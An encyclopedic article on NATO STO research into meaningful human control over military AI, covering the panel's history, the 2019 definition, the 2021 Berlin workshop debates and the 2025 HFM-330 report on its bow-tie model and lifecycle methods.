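# NATO research on meaningful human control and human-autonomy teaming

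## NATO's human factors panel and the idea of human control

NATO's member states do defence research together through the Science and Technology Organization (STO). Since the early 2000s one of its committees, the Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) panel, has run a series of groups on how people supervise automated and AI-based military systems, work alongside them and keep control over them. The first group dealt with uninhabited vehicles, meaning drones and ground or sea robots. A later one, HFM-330, published its final report on "meaningful human control" in December 2025. The phrase comes from campaigners against autonomous weapons, and the panel's researchers have been trying since 2019 to turn it into something engineers can design for.

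### Who does the research and who pays

The STO reports to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body. Its oldest predecessor was an aerospace advisory group that dates from 1952. The STO has its own laboratory, a maritime research centre at La Spezia in Italy, but the work on human control happens in a separate collaborative programme. Nations fund that programme and send their own people to do the research. NATO STO's *Collaborative Programme of Work 2024* (2024) put the network at roughly 5,000 scientists, engineers and analysts from government, industry and universities; NATO now says it has more than 6,000.

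A nation, a scientist in the network, a panel member or a NATO body can suggest a new activity, but at least four nations must back it. The panel must then endorse the proposal unanimously, and a full research proposal also goes to the Science and Technology Board, made up of senior national research officials. Work can start if nobody on the Board objects within two weeks. Unanimous approval to begin the work does not make a group's findings alliance policy.

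A group gets only the studies that its member nations are willing to fund, because NATO headquarters does not commission or pay for experiments on subjects such as operator workload. The nations bring their own equipment, participants and questions, so the studies vary. Replication is hard to arrange because the programme has no common research fund to pay for repeating a Dutch experiment with Canadian crews.

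The evidence an activity produces depends a good deal on its form. An exploratory team is a feasibility study in which experts assess whether a topic deserves a larger effort. It normally produces a problem statement and some terms, not data. A research task group has up to three years and can include field trials and technology demonstrations. Its technical report may contain real measurements, but readers have to separate what the members measured from what they agreed on in discussion. According to a 2019 circular in which Rahmi Er relayed the Turkish defence ministry's account of the rules, exploratory teams last at most a year, and workshops and symposia last one to three days. A workshop is for intensive exchange among experts, so its proceedings mostly record informed opinion. A symposium has keynotes, talks and posters, and its proceedings may include both controlled experiments and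 personal views.

The time limits are flexible. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from a 2024 symposium, refers to four years of work by HFM-330, one year more than the nominal maximum.

Human control is a small part of the panel's work. On 1 January 2024 the STO counted 343 activities, 66 of them under HFM, and much of the panel's list covered subjects such as aircrew fatigue, nutrition and brain injury from repeated blasts. Human-autonomy teaming was one of the panel's four main interests, along with casualty care, chemical and biological defence, and cognitive warfare. Two of the activities the panel carried over into 2024 had "meaningful human control" in their titles.

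### Supervisory control and teaming

The panel's groups began with supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for automated systems, watches them and steps in when needed, without steering them continuously. For example, an operator might give four drones a search area and wait for one of them to detect a vehicle, rather than fly a single drone with a joystick. This appeals to militaries because a larger fleet needs a larger crew if every vehicle needs its own operator. But an operator's attention is limited, two vehicles may need help at the same moment, and an operator who has been looking at one screen has to work out again what was happening on another.

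In human-autonomy teaming (HAT), designers try to have people and automated agents share tasks, information and intent as a team, instead of treating one as the operator and the other as a tool. *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a NASA presentation to the task group HFM-247, describes automation that communicates with its operators in terms of goals and shows the reasoning behind its recommendations. Operators can then adjust their trust to what is appropriate and focus their supervision on the functions that need it. For example, a planning aid might recommend a route and display the threat data behind the choice. An operator who sees that the data are an hour old then has a reason to overrule the recommendation.

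Teaming makes it less clear who has authority. A supervisor has it by definition, but teammates hand work back and forth as circumstances change. A machine that takes over a task at a busy moment is acting partly on its own initiative, which raises the question of whether the person can still determine what happens.

In 2019, an exploratory team reached a working definition of meaningful human control (MHC). It is, in essence, people's ability to make informed choices in time to influence an AI-based system, so as to bring about a wanted effect or prevent an unwanted one. In NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, the members of HFM-330 distinguish real-time control, which people exercise while the system acts, from prior control, which they exercise beforehand through design, testing, rules and planning. They also allow for control that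 several people share. On this view, the system under control is socio-technical, made up of machines, operators, organisations and rules.

### Where the term came from

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. It is named after the treaty article that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. In a briefing that April on British policy towards "killer robots", the organisation argued that people must keep meaningful control over individual attacks.

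The HFM panel's own summary dates the term to 2016, three years too late. A number of delegations took it up in May 2014 in Geneva, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary devices and blinding lasers, held their first expert meeting on lethal autonomous weapons. In 2016 the same states agreed to set up a formal group of governmental experts, which may explain the panel's date.

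The earlier date matters because it links the term to campaigners who wanted a legal limit on weapons. Its vagueness helped them, because a government could favour meaningful human control without saying how much control, by whom or at what stage. The United States kept to its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", from a 2012 Pentagon directive. Calls for a treaty have continued. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control* (2025) quotes a 2023 joint appeal in which the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to negotiate a binding instrument and "preserve human control over the use of force". States still have not agreed on a definition of meaningful human control.

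Engineers cannot do much with the phrase "meaningful human control" as it stands, so researchers have tried to break it into parts. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* offers five for the use of weapons: awareness, weaponeering (matching the weapon to the target and the wanted effect), context control, predictability and accountability. It puts awareness first, on the ground that control depends above all on knowing the weapon. The list is far more usable than the diplomatic phrase, but it would have to be reworked for systems other than weapons, such as software that ranks intelligence reports.

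### Tracking and tracing

The best-known philosophical account, published in 2018 by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, is more general. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, a person has the kind of control that responsibility requires when an action comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended both conditions to combinations of people and machines.

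Their first condition, tracking, requires the system as a whole to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts of the environment that bear on those reasons. For example, the commander of an armed robot guarding a gate has a reason to want it to fire on an attacker. If the attacker drops the weapon and raises both hands, that reason no longer applies and there is a strong reason not to fire. A robot that fires anyway fails this condition, even if its software ran exactly as written.

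The second condition, tracing, requires that an outcome can be followed back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and what effects it may have, and who also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible. This can fail without anyone being careless. Suppose the programmer never knew that the robot would be used in a city, the commander saw only a confidence score, and the operator had half a day's training. All three contributed to the shooting, but none had the understanding that tracing requires.

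Neither condition requires direct manual control. An automatic system confined to a narrow, well-understood setting may satisfy both, but an operator's approval of every shot may not satisfy either if the operator has no means of judging the targets. This account improves on asking only whether there is a "human in the loop". It still needs a way to decide whose reasons should prevail when those of commanders, lawyers and designers conflict. It also sets no thresholds for the conditions, such as how much understanding is enough.

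Tracking is also hard to test, because it concerns what the system would have done in different circumstances. The panel's working definition is easier to test in a laboratory. Researchers can time an operator and find, for example, that the operator needs twelve seconds to intervene but has only eight. But an operator who intervenes in time, on poor information, may still not be serving anyone's considered reasons, so timing measures only part of human control.

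### The groups, and the turn from teaming to control

The table lists the main activities in order, starting with the Human-Electronic Crew workshops, which predate the panel's own groups and treated cockpit automation as a possible crew member. The letters in a joint activity's number stand for the partner panel: AVT for vehicle technology, SCI for systems concepts and integration, IST for information systems.

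| Activity | Dates | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-Electronic Crew | 1988–1997 | Workshops | Aircrew and automation as a team |
| HFM-078/RTG-017 | 2002–2005 | Task group | Human factors of uninhabited vehicles |
| HFM-170 | 2007–2012 | Task group | Supervisory control of several vehicles |
| HFM-217 | May 2012 | Workshop | Supervisory control: methods and interfaces |
| HFM-247 | 2014–2018 | Task group | Human-autonomy teaming |
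| HFM-300 | 2018 | Symposium | Human-autonomy teaming |
| HFM-ET-178 | 2019 | Exploratory team | Meaningful human control |
| HFM-322 | 2021 | Workshop | Meaningful human control |
| HFM-377 | 2024 | Symposium | Meaningful human control in information warfare |
| HFM-330 | Report December 2025 | Task group | Meaningful human control over AI-based systems |
| HFM-AVT-420 | 2025–2028 | Task group | Human-swarm interaction |
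| HFM-SCI-430 | 2025–2028 (planned) | Task group | Human-machine teaming across military networks |
| HFM-IST-ET-240 | From 2025 (planned) | Exploratory team | Control stations and assessment of meaningful human control |

The early groups built directly on one another's work. In the *Introduction* to HFM-170's report, Draper and van Breda (2012) explain that the group started from its predecessor's broad review of human factors in uninhabited vehicles and went on to demonstrate interfaces that let one operator control several vehicles. NATO STO's *Supervisory Control of Multiple Uninhabited Systems* (2012) collects the proceedings of a Prague workshop on the same problem.

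The direction changed at the end of HFM-247, a group on teaming, which proposed six topics for further research and put meaningful human control first. This priority makes sense because the better a machine becomes at acting as a partner, the less one can assume that the human partner decides. By 2018, diplomats in Geneva had also been arguing for four years about what human control over weapons should mean. The exploratory team of 2019 took up the topic, and the workshop and HFM-330 followed. The STO released HFM-330's report on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026).

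The newest entries come from an undated list by the Turkish Ministry of National Defence, *NATO HFM Paneli Devam Eden/Planlanan Faaliyetler*, which marks the swarm group as under way and the other two as planned. The exploratory team on assessment looks like a response to NATO STO's call, in its summary of the 2024 symposium, for robust metrics to evaluate meaningful human control. Teaming also remains a topic, as HFM-SCI-430 shows.

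These groups will work inside a changing organisation. Nordic Defence Sector's *New chief at NATO's research organisation STO* mentions a restructuring of the collaborative programme, and the Tampere Universities blog post *NATO STO 2026 Challenges Universities to Rethink Their Role* says the new structure has nine committees, up from seven in 2024.

Two decades of this work have produced very different kinds of evidence. Some of it is expert agreement, as in the 2019 definition and the 2021 workshop, and HFM-330's report is largely a synthesis. Other work includes team design patterns, which are reusable descriptions of how people and machines divide work and control, and scenario studies, in which experts reason through imagined missions. Researchers have also proposed measures of control and run experiments on workload, trust and over-reliance with operators doing actual tasks. Agreement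 among experts is good evidence of which problems practitioners take seriously, and a pattern or scenario can expose a requirement that designers had missed. Finding out whether a design changes what operators do requires testing it with operators, and the results apply first of all to those operators and that task.

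## What the experts agreed on in 2019 and 2021

The 2019 exploratory team, HFM-ET-178, produced the working definition of meaningful human control but ran no experiments. The definition's four clauses cover informed choice, sufficient time, influence, and effects that people want or want to prevent. In 2021, the panel took the idea to a larger group of experts at a workshop in Berlin. The experts largely agreed on their concerns, but the keynote speakers disagreed about whether meaningful human control exists at all on the battlefield.

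### The definition, clause by clause

The definition concerns an ability, so the number of interventions is a poor measure of control. An operator may have control throughout six hours of watching a drone without touching the controls, or may press "approve" two hundred times without having any control.

*Informed choice* is the most demanding clause. The team listed characteristics of control that help to explain it, including freedom of choice and understanding of both the situation and the system. A person can have some of these and lack others. For example, a patrol ship might use software that labels radar contacts as hostile or harmless. Its developers trained it on open-ocean traffic, but the ship is now in a strait full of fishing boats. The watch officer can see the boats and is free to ignore the labels, but does not know that the software has never processed a fishing fleet. The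 officer understands the situation but not the system, so the choice is not informed.

*Sufficient time* depends on how many decisions the operator has to make as well as how quickly each one must be made. A base-defence system may let its operator veto every shot, which is plenty of control when one drone approaches. If thirty drones arrive within a minute, the operator can still veto each shot but has only two seconds per drone, which is too little time to think about the decision.

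*Influence* can fail even when the operator has both knowledge and time. Suppose a robot submarine is hunting mines, and its operator learns that a friendly vessel will cross its path in ten minutes. If the acoustic link is down, the operator cannot send the submarine a command to avoid the vessel.

The last clause, on *wanted and unwanted effects*, rules out useless influence. For example, a convoy of robot trucks might accept only one remote command, "stop". If the convoy is ambushed, its commander can influence it by stopping the trucks, but cannot get them out.

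A system has to satisfy all four clauses at once, and doing better on one can mean doing worse on another. For example, a fuller explanation of a recommendation helps the operator make a more informed choice, but it takes longer to read.

The definition also does not specify whose wishes count. Under this wording, a commander who wants to carry out an unlawful attack, and has the information, time and means to do it, has meaningful human control. The Delft philosophers' account differs because it requires the system to respond to moral reasons. Engineers can design for this definition without first settling an ethical dispute, but control in this sense does not guarantee that a system's use will be lawful.

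### Five concerns from Berlin

The workshop, HFM-322, took place in October 2021. Twelve core members and more than twenty invited experts worked through six themes, using imagined missions to keep the discussion concrete. They repeatedly raised five concerns: trust, the certification of human-machine teams, metrics, awareness of uncertainty and the "semantic gap".

The participants saw a danger in trusting reliable systems as well as bad ones, because an adversary can exploit the trust operators place in a system that usually works. Matching trust to past reliability does not prevent this, since the adversary can choose when to make the system fail. For example, an enemy might leave a drone detector alone for months while its crew learns that it is nearly always right and stops checking it, then feed it false signals on the day of an attack.

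Human-machine teams are hard to certify because militaries usually approve equipment and qualify people separately. A targeting aid that works well with an experienced crew may work badly with a new one, and a software update can change how the same crew behaves. Certifying the team would mean testing the crew and equipment together, and deciding how much either may change before they must be tested again. That requires metrics, and the participants had not settled on any, though there were ideas such as "ethical neglect tolerance", roughly how long a system can go unattended before it risks acting unethically.

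Uncertainty matters most to the commander who sends a system out. Daniele Amoroso, a professor of international law at the University of Cagliari, gave one of the keynotes. He had just published a paper on this problem with the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini, *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), which takes up a condition from another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls an outcome if some available order would produce it in all relevantly similar situations, and if the outcome would not occur in any of those situations without that order. To know that the condition holds, the commander must be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one he or she has in mind.

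Their example is the Harpy NG, an Israeli munition that can circle an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to destroy. Suppose a radar is on empty ground at launch, and five hours later the enemy moves it next to a hospital. The commander's order was sound at launch, but the circumstances that justified it no longer hold.

The semantic gap is a term from AI research for the fact that machines do not perceive the world as people do. Amoroso and Tamburrini illustrate it with image-recognition systems that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles when researchers deliberately tried to fool them. Recognition software has improved a great deal since those systems were built in the 2010s, but the argument concerns the kind of error more than the rate. A machine that outperforms soldiers on average may still make a disastrous mistake that any soldier would have avoided.

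In a hypothetical example, crews misidentify twenty targets in a thousand and a machine misidentifies five. The machine is better than the crews, but the machine with a person would be better still if that person caught four of its five mistakes and did not overrule it when it was right. Nobody can work out by discussion whether real operators catch more errors than they add.

The participants also wanted the organisation around the operator to let people reject a machine's recommendation without blame. If an officer who wrongly overrules the software faces an inquiry, while a colleague who wrongly follows it can cite its recommendation as a defence, officers will soon learn to follow it. They would then lack the freedom of choice on the 2019 team's list, even if their interface has a good "reject" button.

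### Cummings: certify the team instead

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, told the workshop that meaningful human control does not exist at the tactical level, where crews find and engage particular targets. She thought militaries should certify the human-machine team instead. She had already argued for certifying weapons in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine that bases its argument on two military disasters.

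In 1994, two American F-15 fighters enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, which the pilots had mistaken for Iraqi aircraft. All 26 people on board died. A controller on a nearby radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the fighters from the same plane did not know. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident. In 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a satellite-guided weapon and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process missed the mistake.

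Cummings concludes from these cases that people are bad at the decisions campaigners want to reserve for them when they have little time and poor information. Even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and act. She thinks people have the most meaningful control when they decide in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions. She therefore proposes two layers of certification. A senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate, and testers certify that the weapon can identify and engage it better than people would in similar circumstances.

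She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile passes when targets are fixed and well mapped. In 2019 she judged that machine-learning vision systems did not pass when targets were moving, and added that engineers did not know how to test such systems for possible errors. She believes militaries would be obliged to use a weapon if it proved superior. The print version in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) ends by calling meaningful human control "an illusory concept".

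Cummings's examples support this less well than they first appear to. The F-15 pilots had their fingers on the trigger, but under the 2019 definition they lacked control because the information they needed to make an informed choice was on the radar plane. The case shows that control was missing, not that it was impossible. The embassy case is a bigger problem for her argument. The mistake happened at the planning stage, where people normally have days or weeks to think and where she locates the most meaningful control, and an accurate weapon then carried out the mistaken plan. Cummings acknowledges that people make mistakes at this stage and replies that the line of accountability is at least clear, which is valuable but would not have changed where the bomb fell.

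The dispute is partly over words. Cummings rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" but keeps much of the substance, since HFM-330's members would call certifying a weapon before use "prior control". They still disagree about whether anyone must be able to intervene once the weapon is on its way. Cummings thinks this is unnecessary if the weapon has passed a strict enough test.

### Amoroso: control as a normative question

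Amoroso began by asking which roles law and ethics require people to keep. He and Tamburrini name three in their article. A person must act as a fail-safe, catching malfunctions that would lead to unlawful harm. Someone must be answerable under criminal law, which normally requires proof of intent or knowledge. And a moral agent, which a machine is not, must make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

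In his keynote Amoroso assessed denied, boxed and supervised autonomy. The article explains why he finds none of them adequate as a rule for every weapon. Denied autonomy means that the machine never selects and attacks a target on its own. Applying this everywhere would outlaw Iron Dome and similar defences against incoming rockets and shells, whose autonomy has caused little controversy. Boxed autonomy lets the machine act freely within limits that people set beforehand. The Dutch government favoured a version in which commanders exercise control during planning. This can work for known, mapped targets, but it is poorly suited to the Harpy's nine-hour search. Under supervised autonomy, a person watches and can call off the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this for some defensive systems but expect faster offensive weapons to make the supervision a formality, a problem that automation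 bias makes worse.

They propose matching the level of control to the mission, the place and the way the weapon works. Their scale adapts one by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | Division of work | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Everywhere |
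| 3 | Software selects the target and a person must approve | Targets that people fixed during planning; settings without civilians, such as the high seas |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can veto | Purely defensive use against objects, such as incoming shells |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Nowhere, unless limits on area and time are so tight that people in effect chose the target |

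Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and states would have to agree internationally on every exception. The two had earlier been slightly less strict. Their report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, accepted a veto as sufficient human control for systems defending occupied sites or vehicles, and did not yet restrict this to targets that are objects.

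Their best evidence that the default is workable is the British Brimstone missile. One version searched for targets by itself inside an area the operator had marked out. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow this, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person pick the target by laser. The air force thus accepted tighter control without any treaty. But this example covers only one missile in one campaign, and states have not agreed on the system of exceptions that the proposal needs.

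The two speakers would draw different conclusions from test results. Cummings would accept a weapon that reliably outperforms people. On Amoroso's view, such performance could weaken the case for a human fail-safe but not for the other two roles, since a machine with a perfect record still kills without anyone having decided that this particular person should die. Susanne Burri, a philosopher whom the article discusses, thinks this is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that she reduces a moral decision about a life to a check on whether the target is legitimate, a disagreement that experiments with operators cannot settle.

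The two camps also disagree about accountability. Cummings wants to end American arms manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider a related remedy, making the state that deploys a weapon pay for all the civilian damage it does, but argue that compensation cannot replace punishing individuals for war crimes.

### Miller's evaluation

Christopher Miller, an American human factors researcher, evaluated the workshop. He said the field needs a definition of meaningful human control, a test, a process and metrics, and that the group largely had only the definition.

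With only the definition, a team building a drone control station could claim that its operators make informed choices in sufficient time, and a rival team could look at the same station and disagree. They would need a test to determine who is right, metrics to determine whether the next version gives operators more or less control, and a process for increasing that control.

Miller also remarked that much of the design discussion was not new to AI. The panel's groups had been working on operator attention and supervision since 2002, and conventional autopilots also raise questions about workload and what to display on a screen. Designers can therefore reuse methods they already have, but a recommendation from the workshop is not necessarily a finding about AI. The semantic gap and the difficulty of certifying software whose errors its makers cannot foresee are more likely to be specific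 to AI.

### How much the agreement is worth

The five concerns belong on a designer's checklist, but the workshop is much weaker evidence of how big or common these problems are. Its participants could agree that fear of blame makes operators defer to machines, but they could not say how often this happens or whether a no-blame rule would change it. The thirty participants' views were also not independent, since they heard the same keynotes and discussed the same themes together.

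The way participants were selected further limits what the result shows. About a third of the group were core members, and people who accept an invitation to a workshop on meaningful human control probably tend to think the idea is worth pursuing. Amoroso belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. The organisers deserve credit for giving a keynote to Cummings, who thinks the idea is a mistake, but her invitation does not show how common her view is among engineers or serving officers.

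This kind of selection should make agreement easier to reach, so the remaining disagreements are informative. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, HFM-330's final report found broad consensus that meaningful human control is necessary, but still found differing views on what it involves in practice. A less sympathetic group would probably have disagreed more.

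## The 2025 report on control across a system's life

Christopher Miller, who had concluded in Berlin that the field lacked a test, a process and metrics, was a member of HFM-330. The group's final report is mostly about process, meaning what people can do throughout a system's life so that somebody can still influence it when it matters.

According to Nordic Defence Sector, the group treats control as part of the whole socio-technical system rather than a simple attribute, so securing it takes measures at several stages. An abort button on a drone is of little use if nobody has taught the operator when to press it, or if the operator needs permission from an officer they cannot reach.

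The group identified 17 potential methods for securing control and offers a theory of how they fit together. It does not offer proof that the methods work, and it hopes other researchers will build on them. Several members had already set out much of the reasoning in their own papers, which are more specific about what a development team would do.

### When, by whom and over what

In NATO STO's report, the group sorts control along three dimensions: "when" (real-time or prior), "by whom" (single or distributed) and "what" (direct or indirect).

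A person acting in real time can see the situation but may have no time to think about it, while a planner has time to think but must guess what the situation will be. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues explain in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) that it is usually best to make moral decisions as early as possible while leaving room for last-minute changes. Real-time control is sometimes impossible because the enemy is jamming the radio link, a missile is arriving too fast, or a swarm has far more robots than the unit has operators.

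When people make decisions in advance, it is harder to say which decisions are left to the machine. Van Diggelen and colleagues want people to make every moral decision, meaning any decision that affects human values, but they allow machines to carry out decisions that people have already made. A guided torpedo fits this well, since the crew chose the target before launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a particular ship is a less clear case, and an unmanned boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat is less clear still. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that there is no sharp boundary and that experts must judge each case. Prior control therefore depends on how specific the instruction is, because an order to "neutralise threats" leaves most of the decision to the classifier even though a person gave it.

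Control in armed forces is nearly always distributed among several people. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis by Merel Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli that identifies 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war through the execution of an attack. Different people decide at different stages, each with the information available at their level at the time.

Direct and indirect control are harder to define. In *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (2024), a book chapter that several HFM-330 members helped to write, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues use "direct" for control in the present, like that of a driver at the wheel, and "indirect" for nearly the same thing as prior control. With those definitions, the third dimension, "what", would add very little to "when". It is more useful if direct control means acting on the AI system itself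 and indirect control means acting on something else that shapes the outcome, such as the law, the operator's training or the ground around the machine.

A fictional system can be placed on all three dimensions. In *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues imagine a military base in a city that has suffered months of suicide attacks. The attackers drive cars disguised as civilian traffic and accelerate as they near the gate. The base commander has authorised rapid-fire guns that can stop a light vehicle, and a guard can order them to fire automatically inside a marked zone. Base staff sometimes have to enter that zone because space is short, and the guns may hit them. The guard may also mistake a harmless car for an attacker's, or an attacker's car for a harmless one. The table sorts some of the measures in the paper,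 using the narrower sense of "direct".

| Measure | When | By whom | Over what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials review the guns under existing weapons regulations | Prior | Several people | Indirect: the rules the guns must meet |
| Engineers choose the images that teach the software what a hostile vehicle looks like | Prior | Several people | Direct: the software |
| The commander authorises the guns for a marked zone | Prior | One person | Direct: where the guns may fire |
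| Planners put up a fence | Prior | Several people | Indirect: the surroundings |
| Trainers prepare the guard | Prior | Several people | Indirect: the operator |
| The guard orders the guns to fire | Real time | One person | Direct: the guns |

Only the guard acts in real time. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers the last 100 metres in about seven seconds. In that time, the guard must notice it, decide whether it is an attack and check the zone for colleagues. If planners arranged the barriers to slow every car to 15 kilometres an hour, the guard would have 24 seconds. Concrete blocks might therefore help the guard make an informed choice more than a better classifier would, which is a good reason to consider the machine's surroundings as well as the machine.

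### The candidate methods

The public accounts of the report give only examples of the 17 methods. Nordic Defence Sector mentions design guidelines, metrics for situational awareness (knowing what is going on around you) and organisational training. GovConExec gives much the same examples.

Heijnen and van Diggelen, who both belonged to HFM-330, also worked on a separate list of 15 methods and functions, which may not match the report's list. Heijnen and colleagues sort these by the time between the act of control and the behaviour it is meant to affect. Eleven are used more than a day before that behaviour. For example, legislators can ban a system from cities, auditors can examine its algorithms, and trainers can prepare soldiers for the machine they will use.

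Two more methods work between ten seconds and a day ahead. A soldier can plan a mission jointly with the AI, or call a "play", a routine such as area surveillance that the machine can already perform. Only two methods work in under ten seconds. A remote operator can take over when something unexpected happens, or the system can adjust its level of automation to the situation and the operator's workload.

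So there are many methods for the stages when people have time, but few for the last few seconds, which are the focus of most of the argument about autonomous weapons. Heijnen and colleagues accept that no method guarantees ethical behaviour, but assume that a combination will do better. This is plausible, but several methods can fail for the same reason. If the guard's trainer and the guns' testers both rely on the same engineer's account of which vehicles the software recognises, neither will catch a mistake in that account.

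### Building the bow-tie model

HFM-330's "holistic bow-tie model" is a diagram of how methods at different levels affect one another. Flemisch and colleagues build it up in six steps.

The 2025 report starts with one agent, human or machine, in a feedback loop. The agent perceives a situation, acts on it and perceives the result. It controls the situation if it has enough influence to make it develop, or stay, the way the agent prefers. With less, it only influences the situation. Control therefore requires some ability to perceive and act, and some autonomy, since a person whose every move is dictated by others controls nothing.

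Next they divide the loop into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, following the American fighter pilot John Boyd. They add that people often learn only afterwards whether acting was right. For example, an air-defence officer who holds fire may not know until later whether the aircraft was an airliner or a bomber.

The third step adds other people. In a tank, for example, the commander finds and selects a target and the gunner shoots at it, so two people share one loop. The fourth step adds a machine with its own loop, which may run at a different speed and have different biases. Flemisch and colleagues warn that a person working with a much faster machine may be tempted simply to follow it.

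The fifth step gives the model its shape, which comes from the bow-tie diagrams that safety engineers, notably in the chemical industry, have long used to analyse accidents. These diagrams show a hazardous event, such as a gas leak, in the middle, its possible causes on the left, and its possible consequences and the ways to limit them on the right. Flemisch and colleagues keep this layout but put any critical situation in the middle, whether it ends well or badly, and they want designers to use the diagram before anything has gone wrong. For the base, the middle would be the seconds in which a car approaches the gate. The training images, the marked zone and the guard's instruction would go on the left, and first aid, the investigation and any changes to the guns on the right.

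Finally, they place the human-machine system inside wider layers: systems of systems, then organisations, societies, the Earth and space. All of these have physical, cognitive, ethical and legal aspects. An analyst can then trace, for example, how a parliament's decision leads to a rule of engagement, how the rule shapes the guard's training, and how the training affects what the guard does when a car speeds up.

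Safety engineers can sometimes attach failure rates to the parts of their diagram and estimate how often a leak would end in an explosion. The holistic model, which its authors describe as "a rough mindmap", doesn't allow a similar calculation. It is better suited to finding omissions, such as a plan for the gate that has nothing on the right-hand side. The outermost layers are of doubtful use even for that. The authors advise analysts to stop at the scale beyond which they expect no substantial effects. They also advise including space, partly because humans have always explored new horizons, but an analyst working on a gun at a gate can safely leave it out.

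The more valuable part of the model is how it links ability, authority, autonomy, responsibility, control and accountability. The guard needs the ability to recognise an attack, the authority to order fire and enough autonomy to refuse. A sense of responsibility motivates the guard to seek better control. Accountability comes after the event, and Flemisch and colleagues think it is fair only if the other five were in place.

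The 2025 report also distinguishes effective control from meaningful control. A drug dealer may have perfectly effective control of an attack dog, but in the report's sense control is meaningful only if it also makes sense to the other people it affects, as with a well-trained police dog. This is more demanding than the 2019 definition, under which a commander planning an unlawful attack could have meaningful control. It is also harder to apply, because the people affected may disagree. The report accepts that a system can be under meaningful control for some of them while others find its behaviour unacceptable.

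A person who is held accountable without the matching ability becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs an impact. Flemisch and colleagues mention the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 with a safety driver on board. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge Uber. The case only partly fits Elish's term, because the driver had been looking away from the road and could have done otherwise. But Uber had assigned one person to spend hours watching a car that rarely needed help, and lapses of attention are predictable in such a job.

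### From policy to debrief

Michael Boardman and David McNeish, of Britain's defence research laboratory, describe HFM-330's version of the lifecycle in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. Law, policy, doctrine and organisational culture influence everything else. The stages within those limits are design and development, testing, training and mission planning, the mission and the debrief. Teams may have to go back to an earlier stage at any time, for instance when the policy or the operating environment changes. AutoPractices' *Toolkit of best practices to strengthen human agency across the AI lifecycle* divides the process more finely, into nine stages from before development to review, reuse or retirement.

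A design team would first find out who makes moral decisions, when, and with what information. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend working through scenarios with soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians, including versions in which things go wrong. For example, a robot that searches a house for terrorists may protect the neighbourhood while invading the residents' privacy, and the team has to mark that as a point where a person must decide.

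The team would then write requirements. HFM-330 drafted examples based on six dimensions of control from the 2019 exploratory team: freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. One draft requires a system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation and the state of the system, predict its behaviour, make a decision and act on it. Each project must replace the words in brackets with something measurable. At the gate, the requirement might be that nineteen in twenty guards can stop the guns within three seconds of an alert. The template makes a team less likely to overlook time, but it does not help them choose the time limit or the proportion of guards who must meet it.

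Van Diggelen and colleagues tried an early round of design with the Dutch defence ministry, using an unarmed robot dog with the abilities they expected such robots to have in about eight years. In their scenario, a bomb or an accident has wrecked a block of flats in an invented country. One team searches for victims while another secretly gathers intelligence on possible attackers. Each team has three soldiers and five robots. Eight soldiers walked through the mission on a treadmill in virtual reality and came back a week later to discuss which values were at stake.

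Some of the soldiers said control was important but should not mean approving many of the robot's actions, because that would add to their workload. The designers responded with a requirement to limit communication, and suggested relying more on prior control. The soldiers also said their sense of control suffered when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing, which led to a requirement to show its location and activity. These two findings are in tension, because soldiers want fewer messages but also more information about the robot.

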